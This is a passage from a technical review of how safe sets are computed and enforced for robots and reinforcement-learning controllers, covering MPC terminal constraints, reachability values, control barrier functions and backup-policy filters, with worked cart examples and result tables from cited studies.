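| Condition at the end of the plan | Completed, aborted, failed (α = 2%) | Completed, aborted, failed (α = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69, –, 31 | 69, –, 31 |
| Soft constraint | 69, –, 31 | 69, –, 31 |
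| Soft constraint with safe abort | 70, 11, 19 | 70, 22, 8 |
| Hard constraint with safe abort | 70, 8, 22 | 70, 21, 9 |
| Receding constraint with safe abort | 77, 18, 5 | 77, 20, 3 |

A soft constraint alone made no difference, because the controller incurred the penalty and carried on. Safe abort prevented many failures, particularly with the larger margin. The receding constraint prevented more failures and let the controller complete more tasks. The simulation assumed that the computer finds the stopping path within one 5 ms step, but the slowest calculation took 80 ms.

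*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) solves several planning problems at once, each with the constraint at a different step, and uses the plan that stays safe for longest. In 500 simulations per setting, its task completion rate was 4 to 12 percentage points higher than with the receding constraint, but failures were about as common. Raising the margin from 2% to 15% had a larger effect on safety, reducing the parallel method's failures from 13.4% to 1.8%. With the 2% margin, 91% of attempted safe aborts failed, compared with 37% at 15%, so the learned set must have included many states from which the arm could not stop.

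*Beyond Terminal Constraints* reports tests on a model of the Unitree Z1, a six-joint arm, with four joints moving. The arm had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground, from 400 starting postures. With plans of only 15 steps and no terminal condition, almost 70% of the runs failed. With 45 steps and a margin above 30%, fewer than 2% of the runs using the receding constraint failed. Requiring standstill at the end of every plan produced no failures and needs no learned set, but its tracking cost was more than 30% above the optimum, compared with 15% to 18% for the methods with a learned set. For this arm, the learned set improved performance but allowed occasional failures, so standstill would be the better choice for a designer who cannot accept any.

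The same paper tested its learned set against the theorems' conditions at 100,000 states near the set's boundary. Strict invariance failed at 0.91% of them, and the condition for the receding constraint failed at 0.69%. The parallel method needs a weaker condition, roughly that any plan into the set can be replaced by one that reaches it later, and this failed at 0.02%. Because each condition failed at some states, none of the guarantees strictly applies to this set, and the evidence for its safety is the failure counts.

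Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues also made safe abort fast enough for real use. They restricted the set to states from which the arm can stop within 45 steps, and ran a single iteration of the solver instead of waiting for it to converge. Of 423 stopping calculations, 99.76% finished within 5 ms. They then ran the receding-constraint controller on a real Z1 arm, which followed a box held by a person who tried to lead the arm into obstacles. The arm broke no limits. Because the joints had high friction, the controller planned from its own previous prediction rather than from the measured state, and the arm's built-in controller tracked the result. The experiment shows that the method can run on hardware, but not how the planner responds when the arm departs from the plan.

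## How are safe sets computed or learned?

The cart's maximal safe set can be derived in a few lines of algebra, and a linear-quadratic regulator gives a small terminal set for a drone near hover. Finding larger sets for more complicated systems requires an algorithm. *VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) describes this computation as extremely challenging in general, except for linear systems with linear constraints.

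### Stepping backwards with polytopes

Suppose that the dynamics are linear, s′ = As + Bu, and that every limit caps a weighted sum of states or of inputs. The constraint set C₀ is then a polytope. Backward set iteration repeatedly removes the states from which the system cannot land in what remains:

Cₖ₊₁ = {s in Cₖ : As + Bu is in Cₖ for some admissible u}.

The set Cₖ contains the states from which the system can stay within its limits for k more steps. If an iteration removes no states, every remaining state has an input that keeps the system in the set, so the set is control-invariant. No iteration removes a safe state, so the result is the maximal safe set.

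With ten decisions a second, the cart obeys x′ = x + 0.1v + 0.005u and v′ = v + 0.1u. Full braking is the most favourable input for the limit x ≤ 1, so the first iteration adds the condition x + 0.1v ≤ 1.005, the second adds x + 0.2v ≤ 1.02, and the kth adds

x + (k/10)v ≤ 1 + k²/200.

Each of these lines touches the parabola x + v²/2 = 1 at v = k/10. At x = 0.5 m, the highest permitted speed falls from 5.05 m/s after one iteration to 2.6 m/s after two, 1.25 m/s after five and 1 m/s after ten. The set stops changing after 20 iterations, when it has 42 flat faces. It is slightly larger than the set inside the parabolas because the calculation checks the limits only ten times a second. Between checks, the cart can overrun the limit by up to 1.25 mm.

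The method also handles bounded disturbances by requiring the next state to be in the set for every possible disturbance. If wind can accelerate the cart by up to 0.2 m/s², only 0.8 m/s² of deceleration is guaranteed, and the highest safe speed at 0.5 m drops to 0.89 m/s.

If the designer stops this iteration early, Cₖ is an outer approximation, which contains every safe state and some that are certain to fail later. The designer can instead start with a small set that is known to be safe, such as standstill, and add the states that can reach it in one step, then in two, and so on. Every set along the way contains only safe states, so stopping early yields an inner approximation. The cart's safe set in the previous section grew this way as the plan became longer.

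Polytopes become harder to compute with as the number of states grows. To compute each new set, the program has to eliminate u from a list of inequalities, and eliminating one input from m inequalities can leave as many as m²/4. For some systems, the sets also keep changing however long the iteration runs.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on a grid

Nonlinear dynamics give these sets curved boundaries, which a list of flat faces can't describe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability represents the set by a function instead. Let g(s) be the constraint margin, which is 1 − |x| for the cart. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the system reaches from s onwards under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. The maximal safe set contains exactly the states where V(s) ≥ 0. For a cart at x = 0.5 m moving right, V = 0.5 − v²/2, the margin left when it stops. At 1.2 m/s, V is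 −0.22 m, so the state is unsafe.

A solver stores V at the points of a grid, sets it equal to g, and works backwards in time. In the standard scheme that Derajić describes, each step of length Δt has two parts:

Ṽ = V + Δt · maxᵤ min_w ∇V·f(s, u, w)
V ← min(Ṽ, g)

Here f gives the rate of change of the state. The first line raises or lowers V according to where the best input can take the system against the worst disturbance. The second caps V at the present margin, because the smallest margin along a trajectory cannot exceed the margin at its start. The solver repeats both until V stops changing. These updates leave the cart's formula, 1 − x − v²/2, unchanged. As the cart moves, the formula's value changes at the rate −v(1 + u), and the best the controller can do is hold this rate at zero by braking fully.

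The method handles nonlinear dynamics and worst-case disturbances, and the gradient of V indicates the best evasive input. However, the computation and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per dimension, two dimensions need 10⁴ cells, five need 10¹⁰ and ten need 10²⁰. At four bytes per cell, the ten-dimensional grid would take up 400 million terabytes. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six state variables, and the resolution suffers well before that. For a ground robot with five state variables, the grid had 50 points for each position coordinate but only seven each for the heading and the two velocities.

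### Sampling only the boundary

Most points in a grid lie deep inside the safe set or far outside it, where it is obvious whether a state is safe. La Rocca and colleagues compute points on the boundary directly, using a method for robot arms called viability-boundary optimal control (VBOC). For a fixed posture and direction of joint motion, an optimiser searches for the highest initial speed from which the arm can still come to rest without breaking a position, speed or torque limit.

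The solution lies on the boundary, because if the arm could start slightly faster and still stop, the optimiser would have returned the higher speed. This holds even if the solution is only locally optimal. The plan must be long enough for the arm to stop, so the program lengthens it until the highest speed no longer rises. For the cart at x = 0.5 m, heading right, the highest speed is 1 m/s.

One solution can supply many training points because the later part of its trajectory often runs along the boundary too. A cart that starts at the left wall at 2 m/s and brakes fully traces the whole parabola. For a single pendulum, two trajectories provided all the training data.

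A neural network then learns the highest safe speed for each posture and direction. These speeds describe the whole safe set, because an arm that can stop from one speed can also stop from any lower speed in the same direction by following the same path in slow motion. At a fraction α of the original speed, the torque needed for the motion is multiplied by α², while the torque that supports the arm against gravity stays the same. The total therefore lies between the torque of the original motion and the torque for holding still, so the motors can supply it as long as they can hold the arm up in every posture.

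La Rocca and colleagues compared VBOC with active learning and a neural version of the Hamilton–Jacobi method. Active learning tests whether sampled states are safe, concentrating on those near its current estimate of the boundary. The neural Hamilton–Jacobi method fits a new network at each step backward in time. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in rad/s, of each method's estimate of the highest safe speed for joints limited to 10 rad/s.

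| System | State variables | VBOC | Active learning | Neural Hamilton–Jacobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Triple pendulum | 6 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.0 |

For the single pendulum, VBOC took 13 seconds, active learning 22 seconds and the Hamilton–Jacobi baseline 117 seconds. For the triple pendulum, active learning needed six hours to reach an accuracy that VBOC reached in under 30 minutes. The Hamilton–Jacobi baseline accumulates errors because it trains each network on the output of the previous one. Its results are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of an exact grid solver.

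VBOC only postpones the exponential growth, because the boundary has just one dimension fewer than the set. For six state variables, covering the boundary with 100 points per dimension would still take 10¹⁰ points. With the data La Rocca and colleagues used for the triple pendulum, the network's error on new states was twice its error on the training data.

### A safety value that an agent can learn

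VBOC and the grid solver both need the equations of motion. A reinforcement learning agent may have only recorded transitions from s to s′, from which it has to learn V by repeated updates. The natural update comes from the equation

V(s) = min(g(s), maxᵤ V(s′)),

since the smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest one later. The trouble is that this equation has many solutions. Suppose the walls are lines on the floor and the cart can overrun them by at most 1 m, so that g is never below −1. Then V = −1 everywhere satisfies the equation, although it marks every state as unsafe. A learner that starts from this estimate never leaves it.

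Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 with a discount factor. Suppose that the episode ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. If it ends, the result is the present margin. If it continues, the result is the smaller of the present margin and the best value available at the next state. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ·min(g(s), maxᵤ V(s′)).

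If two estimates of V differ by at most δ, they differ by at most γδ after one update, because neither the maximum over inputs nor the minimum with g can increase the difference, and the factor γ shrinks it. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any initial estimate. The false solution in the example no longer satisfies the equation, because one update with γ = 0.99 raises it from −1 to −0.98 in the middle of the track, where g = 1. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) prove the same contraction for the safety value of a given policy under adversarial disturbances in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*.

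### What the discount costs

The discount makes some doomed states look safe. Suppose that the margin is +1 until an unavoidable failure N steps away and −1 from then on. The failed state has a value of −1. One step earlier, the value is (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ. Each further step back multiplies the distance from 1 by γ, so N steps before the failure

V = 1 − 2γᴺ.

With γ = 0.99, this is positive for every N ≥ 69. If the controller acts 50 times a second, a state therefore counts as safe even when a crash is certain to happen in 1.4 seconds.

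Discounting can only raise the value, because it mixes in some of g, and the term min(g, max V′) is never larger than g. Even an exact solution of the discounted equation therefore gives an outer approximation of the maximal safe set.

A margin that shrinks gradually, such as a distance, reduces the error because the value starts to fall before failure. The table below gives the highest speed towards the wall that the discounted value classifies as safe for the cart at x = 0.5 m. The correct limit is 1 m/s.

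| γ | 10 decisions per second | 50 decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.25 m/s | 2.97 m/s |
| 0.99 | 1.02 m/s | 1.09 m/s |
| 0.999 | 1.00 m/s | 1.01 m/s |

The same γ is less accurate at the higher rate because it covers less time. Starting at 1.09 m/s, the cart would hit the wall at more than 0.4 m/s.

As γ approaches 1, the computed safe set converges to the true one. At γ = 0.999, the state in the first example looks safe only if the failure is at least 693 steps away. However, a higher γ slows learning. Reducing an initial error to 1% of its original size can take 459 updates of every state at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. A common compromise is to start training with a lower γ and raise it in stages.

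### The safety value as a constraint

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the cost budget of a CMDP with a safety value. The agent maximises its expected return subject to V^π(s) ≥ 0, where V^π is the safety value of its own policy π. It learns V^π from the discounted equation, with the policy's action in place of the best one.

This constraint allows no violation at any step. A policy that takes the cart 10 cm past its line has an undiscounted value of −0.1 whether the overrun lasts one step or a hundred, and it violates the constraint either way. The constraint also applies to each state separately, so a single Lagrange multiplier is not enough, and a second network outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state. In states where no policy can satisfy the constraint, λ(s) keeps growing, and the policy ends up minimizing the violation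 regardless of reward.

Yu and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum if the safety value is learned fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The set V^π ≥ 0 describes where the current policy is safe, so early in training it can be much smaller than the maximal safe set. With γ below 1, discounting also makes the set optimistic, so it can include states from which the policy later violates the constraints.

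### Learning where to stay, then how to get there

A controller that has to hover or hold a position must reach a target region and stay there, as well as avoid failure. Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024) train two safety values in succession for this problem in *Solving Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems Using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*. The first identifies the states in the target region from which the system can remain in the region forever. The second uses this smaller set as the target and identifies the states from which the system can reach it without hitting an obstacle. At run time, the controller follows the policy learned with the second value until the system enters the smaller set, then switches to the policy learned with the first.

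Let ḡ be the smaller of the margin to the edge of the target region and the margin to the nearest obstacle. The value for staying satisfies

H(s) = min(ḡ(s), γ·maxᵤ min_w H(s′)).

This form discounts the margins themselves. A system that can stay within the constraints forever has H = 0, and one that must fail in N steps with a margin of −1 has H = −γᴺ. The sign is correct for any γ, unlike in the equation with (1 − γ)g. But when the failure is distant, H is as close to zero as the discounted cost of a CMDP, so a network can easily get the sign wrong.

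Their simplest test uses a cart that can accelerate at 3 m/s² while a disturbance pushes it with up to 2 m/s², so it can count on only 1 m/s² of braking. The target is the stretch within 1 m of the origin, so the set where the cart can stay has the boundary x + v²/2 = 1, as in the earlier sections. Using a table instead of a neural network, the method found a reach-avoid-stay set with an area of 17.02, compared with 1.98 for an existing method based on Lyapunov and barrier functions.

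Two larger simulations used neural networks. In one, an air taxi had to reach a drop-off point, with 18 state variables including those of two other drones. In the other, a drone followed a ground vehicle. Chenevert and colleagues started 1,000 runs of each simulation from states inside the learned set and compared their controller with one trained only to reach the target safely.

| Task and controller | Reached the target safely | Reached it and stayed |
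|---|---|---|
| Air taxi, reach-avoid-stay | 94.3% | 93.0% |
| Air taxi, reach-avoid only | 98.9% | 0% |
| Following a vehicle, reach-avoid-stay | 98.8% | 94.1% |
| Following a vehicle, reach-avoid only | 99.8% | 91.4% |

The reach-avoid air taxi arrived too fast to stop, much like the cart that was rewarded only for reaching x = 0.9 m. The difference almost disappeared in the second task, probably because a drone that approaches too fast does badly when the other vehicle can turn away, so even the simpler controller had learned to approach carefully. Chenevert and colleagues also flew small drones in both scenarios.

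### One value for the task and for safety

A learner with separate values for reward and safety still has to combine them. Rao and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, do so in a single joint value. Without the disturbance, their equation for the value of taking action u in state s is

Q(s, u) = (1 − γ)·min(r, g) + γ·min(r + maxᵤ′ Q(s′, u′), Q_safe(s, u)).

Q_safe is the discounted safety value of taking action u now and following the joint policy afterwards. When γ is close to 1, Q is roughly the smaller of the task value and the safety value. Rewards are never negative in this method, so an unsafe action, which has a negative safety value, scores below any safe one regardless of its reward.

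The cap can also distort the choice between safe actions. Suppose that three actions have the following values.

| Action | Task value | Safety value | Joint value | Joint value with margins × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −20 | −20 | −200 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

C is safe and earns the most, but the agent first prefers B because the cap holds C down to 5. Multiplying all margins by K = 10 lifts the cap, and C wins. Rao and colleagues prove that a factor of

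K = (2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)δ)

is enough, where R is the highest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value that the safe policies have anywhere in the maximal safe set. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, K has to be 1,010. A cart at rest against the wall has a margin of exactly zero, so for the cart δ is zero and no finite K meets the condition. In such cases the paper bounds the lost reward, which can vanish as K grows. But very large factors make the learning numerically unstable, so in practice K is a setting to tune.

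The two values depend on each other, because Q determines the policy and Q_safe evaluates it. The algorithm updates Q_safe with larger steps so that it keeps up with the policy. The convergence proof applies to values stored in tables rather than neural networks, and it assumes that learning gets close to a safe solution.

For continuous tasks, Rao and colleagues built a neural version on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. They tested it in 11 simulated environments against an adversary that tried to cause violations, with five training runs and 300 test episodes per run. The table shows the average reward for four environments, with the average cost per episode in brackets.

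| Environment | Joint value | Safety filter | PPO with a multiplier | SAC with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0) | 973 (0) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 1,783 (0) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (153) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| Walker with a speed limit | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 1,583 (1.56) | 462 (0.76) |

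The joint value averaged at most 0.03 violations per episode in every environment. It earned more reward than the safety filter in ten of the 11, although the filter was about as safe in most of them. The Lagrangian methods sometimes earned more reward but were erratic. The reported spread suggests that the cost of 153 for the half-cheetah, for instance, came almost entirely from one of the five training runs.

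### Why a guarantee needs an inner approximation

One doomed state in a terminal set is enough to break the proof of recursive feasibility, because a plan may end there. Planners are also drawn to such errors. High speeds close to the boundary often give the best performance, so a planner that maximises performance will visit the wrongly accepted states more often than a random sample would suggest. An inner approximation excludes them, and the safe states it leaves out cost only performance. (It may still need a further condition, such as invariance, for the next plan to exist.)

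Training does not guarantee an inner approximation. A squared-error loss penalises an overestimate of the safe speed as much as an underestimate of the same size, and near the boundary the network will usually make both. Chenevert and colleagues prove that, with exact values, every state in the reach-avoid-stay set leads to success, even against the worst disturbance. But 6% to 7% of runs that started in their learned sets failed to reach the target and stay there, and the disturbances in the air-taxi test were random rather than worst-case.

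If the designer knew that the learned value was never wrong by more than ε, the states with a learned value of at least ε would form an inner approximation of the safe set. The average error doesn't provide this bound, because the error at some states can be much larger. Designers therefore either choose a margin by experiment, as for receding-constraint MPC, or verify or statistically test the learned set afterwards. A safety filter can also avoid computing an explicit set by simulating a backup policy at every step.

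### Safe sets from a robot's live surroundings

All the methods so far compute a set for one fixed arrangement of obstacles, but a mobile robot discovers obstacles as it moves. Solving the Hamilton–Jacobi problem for a single new map took Derajić one to two seconds, even for robots with three to five state variables. Derajić's dissertation of October 2026 moves this work to the training phase. A large network, trained on solved examples, receives the current map of distances to obstacles and, in about 2 ms, outputs the weights of a small network that represents the safety value for those surroundings. While searching for a plan, the planner queries only the small network, which has about 3,600 weights.

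The network was trained on 2,500 maps of a simulated warehouse, each 6 m square, expanded to 20,000 by rotation and mirroring. With an ordinary squared error, it wrongly classified 2.0% of all grid states as safe. Giving more weight to errors near the boundary reduced this to 1.6%.

Derajić used the result as the terminal constraint of a planner on a delivery robot. The robot always drives forward at a constant speed, so it cannot use standstill as its terminal set. In the model, it travels at 0.5 m/s and turns at up to 0.25 rad/s, so its tightest turn has a radius of 2 m. The table shows how often it reached its goal in ten arrangements of real obstacles, without retraining after the simulation.

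| Length of the plan | Distance limit only | Distance limit and capped approach rate | Learned terminal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1 s | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 s | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 s | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The learned set helped most when the plan was short.

A later version also rules out one kind of error by construction. The network no longer predicts the safety value itself, but a correction r̂ that cannot be negative:

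V̂ = g − r̂.

For the cart moving right, the correct r̂ is the stopping distance, v²/2. Since V̂ never exceeds g, the learned set cannot include a state inside an obstacle on the map, however bad the prediction. It can still include a state from which the cart cannot avoid hitting an obstacle. At x = 0.5 m and 1.2 m/s, the correct r̂ is 0.72 m. If the network predicts 0.45 m instead, V̂ is +0.05 and the learned set wrongly includes the state. The formula therefore does not guarantee an inner approximation of the maximal safe set.

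Derajić extends this version to moving obstacles by giving the network maps of the obstacles' future positions, assuming they keep their current velocity. Another method produces training examples for robots with too many state variables for a grid. It searches over sequences of extreme inputs, such as full braking and full acceleration, and has been used on systems with up to 13 state variables. An example is too cautious if the search misses the best sequence, and too optimistic if the search stops too early to detect a later collision.

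The resulting set can only account for obstacles the sensors have detected. A newly detected obstacle can shrink the set so much that the robot is no longer inside it, and avoiding that obstacle may conflict with avoiding the ones already on the map. Derajić therefore assumes that undetected obstacles are always far enough away for the robot to avoid them once it detects them. Whether this holds depends on the robot's speed and sensors. If a robot can brake at 1 m/s² and sees 2 m ahead, it must drive no faster than 2 m/s to stop in time, even if its sensors and brakes respond instantly.

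## How can an agent's actions be confined to a safe set?

A safe set protects a system only if something prevents the policy from taking actions that lead out of it. A predictive safety filter does this by searching at every step for a plan that ends in a terminal safe set. Other filters replace the search with a formula, a simulation or a neural network. A designer can also avoid the need for a filter by restricting the agent to a list of actions certified as safe.

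### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is nonnegative on a safe set and negative outside it. The filter lets h fall, but only at a limited rate:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where the designer chooses the decay rate α > 0. While this condition holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt). It can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative, so the system stays in the set.

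For the cart moving right, a suitable function is the distance that would remain to the wall after full braking:

h = 1 − x − v²/2.

It changes at the rate −v(1 + u), so the condition becomes a limit on the input:

u ≤ −1 + αh/v.

In the middle of the track at 1 m/s, h is 0.5. With α = 1, the filter requires braking of at least 0.5 m/s². With α = 4, the limit is u ≤ 1, which the motor cannot exceed, so the filter leaves every action unchanged.

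| Speed at the centre | h | Highest input with α = 1 | Highest input with α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.875 | +0.75 | no restriction |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.5 | −0.5 | no restriction |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.28 | −0.77 | −0.07 |
| 1.4 m/s | 0.02 | −0.99 | −0.94 |

The higher the decay rate, the later and harder the filter intervenes. On the boundary, where h = 0, it requires full braking at any decay rate. The cart can always meet the condition, because full braking keeps h constant.

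With several inputs, the filter applies the admissible input closest to the proposed one. Many vehicles and robots have control-affine dynamics, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The condition is then linear in u, so the closest input can be found by solving a small quadratic programme.

The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a digital controller holds each input until its next update. This limits how high α can be. At x = 0.22 m and 1.2 m/s, h is 0.06, and a filter with α = 20 lets the cart coast. If the controller updates ten times a second, the cart will be at 0.34 m by the next update, with 0.66 m left but needing 0.72 m to stop.

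### Barriers that ignore the input limits

A CBF is easy to use but hard to find. The obvious candidate for the cart is the distance to the wall, 1 − x. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain u, so the condition says nothing about the action. A common remedy, the high-order CBF, applies the condition twice. The first application turns the distance into a speed limit,

v ≤ a(1 − x),

and the second restricts u so that the cart obeys this limit.

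This recipe does not guarantee that the motor can brake hard enough to obey the speed limit. A cart moving towards the wall at the limit has to brake at a·v. The limit peaks at 2a at the far left, so the cart may need to brake at 2a², which is within the motor's 1 m/s² only if a is at most 0.71. With a = 0.71, the cart may travel at only 0.35 m/s at x = 0.5 m, although it could stop safely from 1 m/s, and the resulting set covers 53% of the maximal safe set. With a = 3, the cart may travel at 1.5 m/s at the same point, but obeying the limit would take 4.5 m/s² of braking.

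### Switching to a backup controller

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy, and a rule for when and how to intervene. In the simplest rule, the learned policy acts while the margin is above a threshold, and the fallback policy takes over otherwise. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and the system that rescued the F-16 pilot worked this way.

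For the cart, the fallback policy is full braking, and the monitor can check whether full braking after the proposed action would still stop the cart in time. Suppose again that a policy always proposes full acceleration, starting from the centre at 1 m/s. The monitor accepts two proposals and rejects the third, when the cart is at 0.22 m and moving at 1.2 m/s. The switching filter then brakes fully, whereas a predictive filter braked at half strength here. The switching filter keeps braking until the cart has slowed to 0.2 m/s, allows one step of full acceleration, and then has to brake fully again. This rapid alternation, known as chattering, can wear out hardware and make the motion unsteady.

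Switching is safe only if the fallback policy works from every state in which it may have to take over. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) uses an LQR as the fallback for balancing tasks. The agent chooses both an input and how long to hold it. A monitor predicts one critical quantity, such as the angle of a pendulum, at the end of that interval. If the predicted value is too large, the LQR takes over and acts at the shortest interval.

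They prove that the LQR's Lyapunov function does not rise from one decision to the next if

P − MᵀPM has no negative eigenvalues,

where P defines the Lyapunov function and M maps the state at one decision to the state at the next. The proof applies to the linearised system and requires that the LQR's command stay within the motor's limits. The threshold on the angle alone cannot ensure the latter, because the command also depends on how fast the pendulum is rotating.

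The condition holds for the pendulum, cart-pole and planar quadrotor, but fails for a 12-state quadrotor at the chosen interval. The learned policy still flew that quadrotor without triggering the fallback, so the result is evidence about the policy but doesn't show whether the fallback would have worked.

On the three simpler systems, Haroon and colleagues also trained an agent with a Lagrange multiplier on the same safety condition. Its average interval between decisions was 21–52% shorter than the fallback agent's, and its violation rate reached 35%.

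### Blending instead of switching

Cao and colleagues replace the switch with a weighted average:

applied action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks. If the policy proposes +1 for the cart and the safe action is −1, λ = 0.75 gives −0.5. The blend also reduces the random variation that the agent adds to its actions to explore. At λ = 0.5, the standard deviation of this variation is half its original value.

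The weight λ on the safe action can be chosen by limiting the probability that the applied action has a negative margin. Suppose the proposed actions have an average margin of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the safe action has a margin of 0.3, and the limit is 5%. If the margin is normally distributed and changes linearly between the two actions, the smallest sufficient λ is about 0.18. The applied actions then have an average margin of 0.135 with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the average is about 1.645 standard deviations above zero, as the 5% limit requires.

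This rule makes the transition smooth but permits a small risk at each step, which accumulates over an episode. The method therefore still allows a hard switch when an action fails a separate safety check. Cao and colleagues used this method to train an agent on a physical cart-pole.

### Filters that use a learned critic

All these filters need a barrier function or a fallback policy, which designers usually derive from a model. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) learns the filter from experience instead. A network called a safety critic estimates Q(s, u), the worst violation that will follow if the system takes action u in state s and then acts as safely as possible. Q is the safety value from the previous section with the sign reversed, so an action is acceptable if Q is zero or negative.

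Searching for the closest acceptable action at every step would be slow for a robot with many joints. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second network to correct the proposed action directly. It minimises

‖applied − proposed‖² + λ·max(0, Q(s, applied) + δ),

where δ is a safety margin and λ is now a penalty weight. If no action is acceptable, the second term favours the action with the least predicted harm. An exact minimiser would come within D²/λ of the lowest possible Q, where D is the largest distance between two actions. For the cart, D = 2, so λ = 100 would leave at most 4 cm of avoidable overrun according to the critic.

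The first test of FAITH uses the same limits as the cart, |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1. The reward draws the cart towards targets outside the walls, which are only lines here, so the cart can cross them. FAITH kept the cart within its limits in every run that started in the maximal safe set. Its return was −220.6, close to the −219.4 of a controller that knows the exact boundary. When the starting state made a violation unavoidable, the average overrun was 0.15 m, the theoretical minimum for the sampled starting states.

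The test also included filters that impose the speed limit v ≤ a(1 − x) without accounting for the motor. With a = 0.5, 99.95% of runs from recoverable states were safe, but the return fell to −241. With a = 3, none were safe, as the calculation above suggests.

On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, the FAITH filter kept every part of the robot out of a protected area in all but two of 4,096 walking trials. Without the filter, 80% of the trials were safe. When the robot was also pushed, 85% of trials were safe with the filter and 22% without it. The robot sometimes avoided the protected area by falling away from it. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the behaviour on a real humanoid, but did not measure a failure rate.

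The filter has no formal guarantee of safety. Discounting makes some states look safe even though a violation is unavoidable from them, the finite penalty can permit a violation, and either network can be wrong. Safety also depends heavily on the settings. On the cart, only 0.01% of runs from recoverable states stayed safe when the maximum penalty was a quarter of its usual value, compared with 99.99% when it was half.

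### Enlarging a certified set with a backup policy

A designer who has a model can guarantee safety without finding a barrier function for the whole safe set. The method starts with a small certified base set, such as an LQR ellipsoid, and adds every state from which a fixed backup policy returns to the base set within T seconds without breaking a limit. At each step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state to check that the state is still in this larger set.

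The enlarged set is control-invariant because the backup policy takes the system from any state in it to the base set without leaving the enlarged set, and the certified controller then keeps the system in the base set.

The backup policy needs no certificate. If it is poor, it fails in simulation from many states, and the filter treats those states as unsafe. For the cart, standstill can serve as the base set. Full braking as the backup policy recovers the entire maximal safe set with a two-second horizon, while half-strength braking recovers at most 71% of it.

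A backup CBF turns this simulation into limits on the current action. After t seconds of full braking, the cart's distance to the wall would be

m(t) = 1 − x − vt + t²/2.

The current input affects this future distance, even though it has no immediate effect on the current one. Applying the CBF condition to each predicted distance gives

u ≤ −1 + αm(t)/t

for every t up to the moment the cart stops. At the centre with v = 1 m/s and α = 1, the limit is +0.25 for t = 0.5 s and −0.5 for t = 1 s, when the cart comes to rest. The strictest limit is therefore the same as the one from the explicit barrier function, but the designer didn't have to derive that function. A further condition ensures that the simulated path ends in the base set.

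Model predictive shielding (MPS) uses the same simulation to switch between policies. It accepts an action if the backup policy can still recover from the next state, and otherwise hands control to the backup policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that MPS is a special case of gatekeeper, a more general switching method. It also points out that these filters are often conservative because they judge safety by whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, not by whether the learned policy would remain safe. If the cart's backup policy brakes at half strength, for instance, the filter rejects a speed of 0.9 m/s at x = 0.5 m even when the learned policy is about to brake fully and would stop in time.

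### Learning the backup policy

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reduces this conservatism by learning a better backup policy. Its method, PS2-RL, has two phases. In the first, an agent learns to reach the base set quickly and safely. The agent's value is β^N if it arrives after N steps without breaking a limit and zero otherwise, with β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.99, the value is 0.61 for arriving after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100.

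The second phase freezes the backup policy and trains another policy for the task. The last layer of this policy's network is a filter that projects the network's output onto the actions the backup CBF permits. The projection is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the network's output would change the applied action. If the system starts in the enlarged set and the model is correct, the projection keeps it there regardless of how well either phase goes, even if the task policy is untrained.

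In both tests, following the reference path exactly would break a limit. The first test used a unicycle model, which describes a vehicle by its lateral position, speed and heading. The vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 m to either side, but its lane extended only 1.8 m from the centre. The second test used a quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to fly a vertical loop in about two seconds. The loop reached a height of 3.5 m, but the ceiling was at 3 m.

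Each method was trained ten times, and each resulting policy was evaluated in 1,000 episodes. The first four methods in the table are constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and versions of soft actor-critic (SAC) with a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier. Tracking errors are root-mean-square values.

| Method | Unicycle: safe episodes | Unicycle: lateral error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
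|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC with a multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
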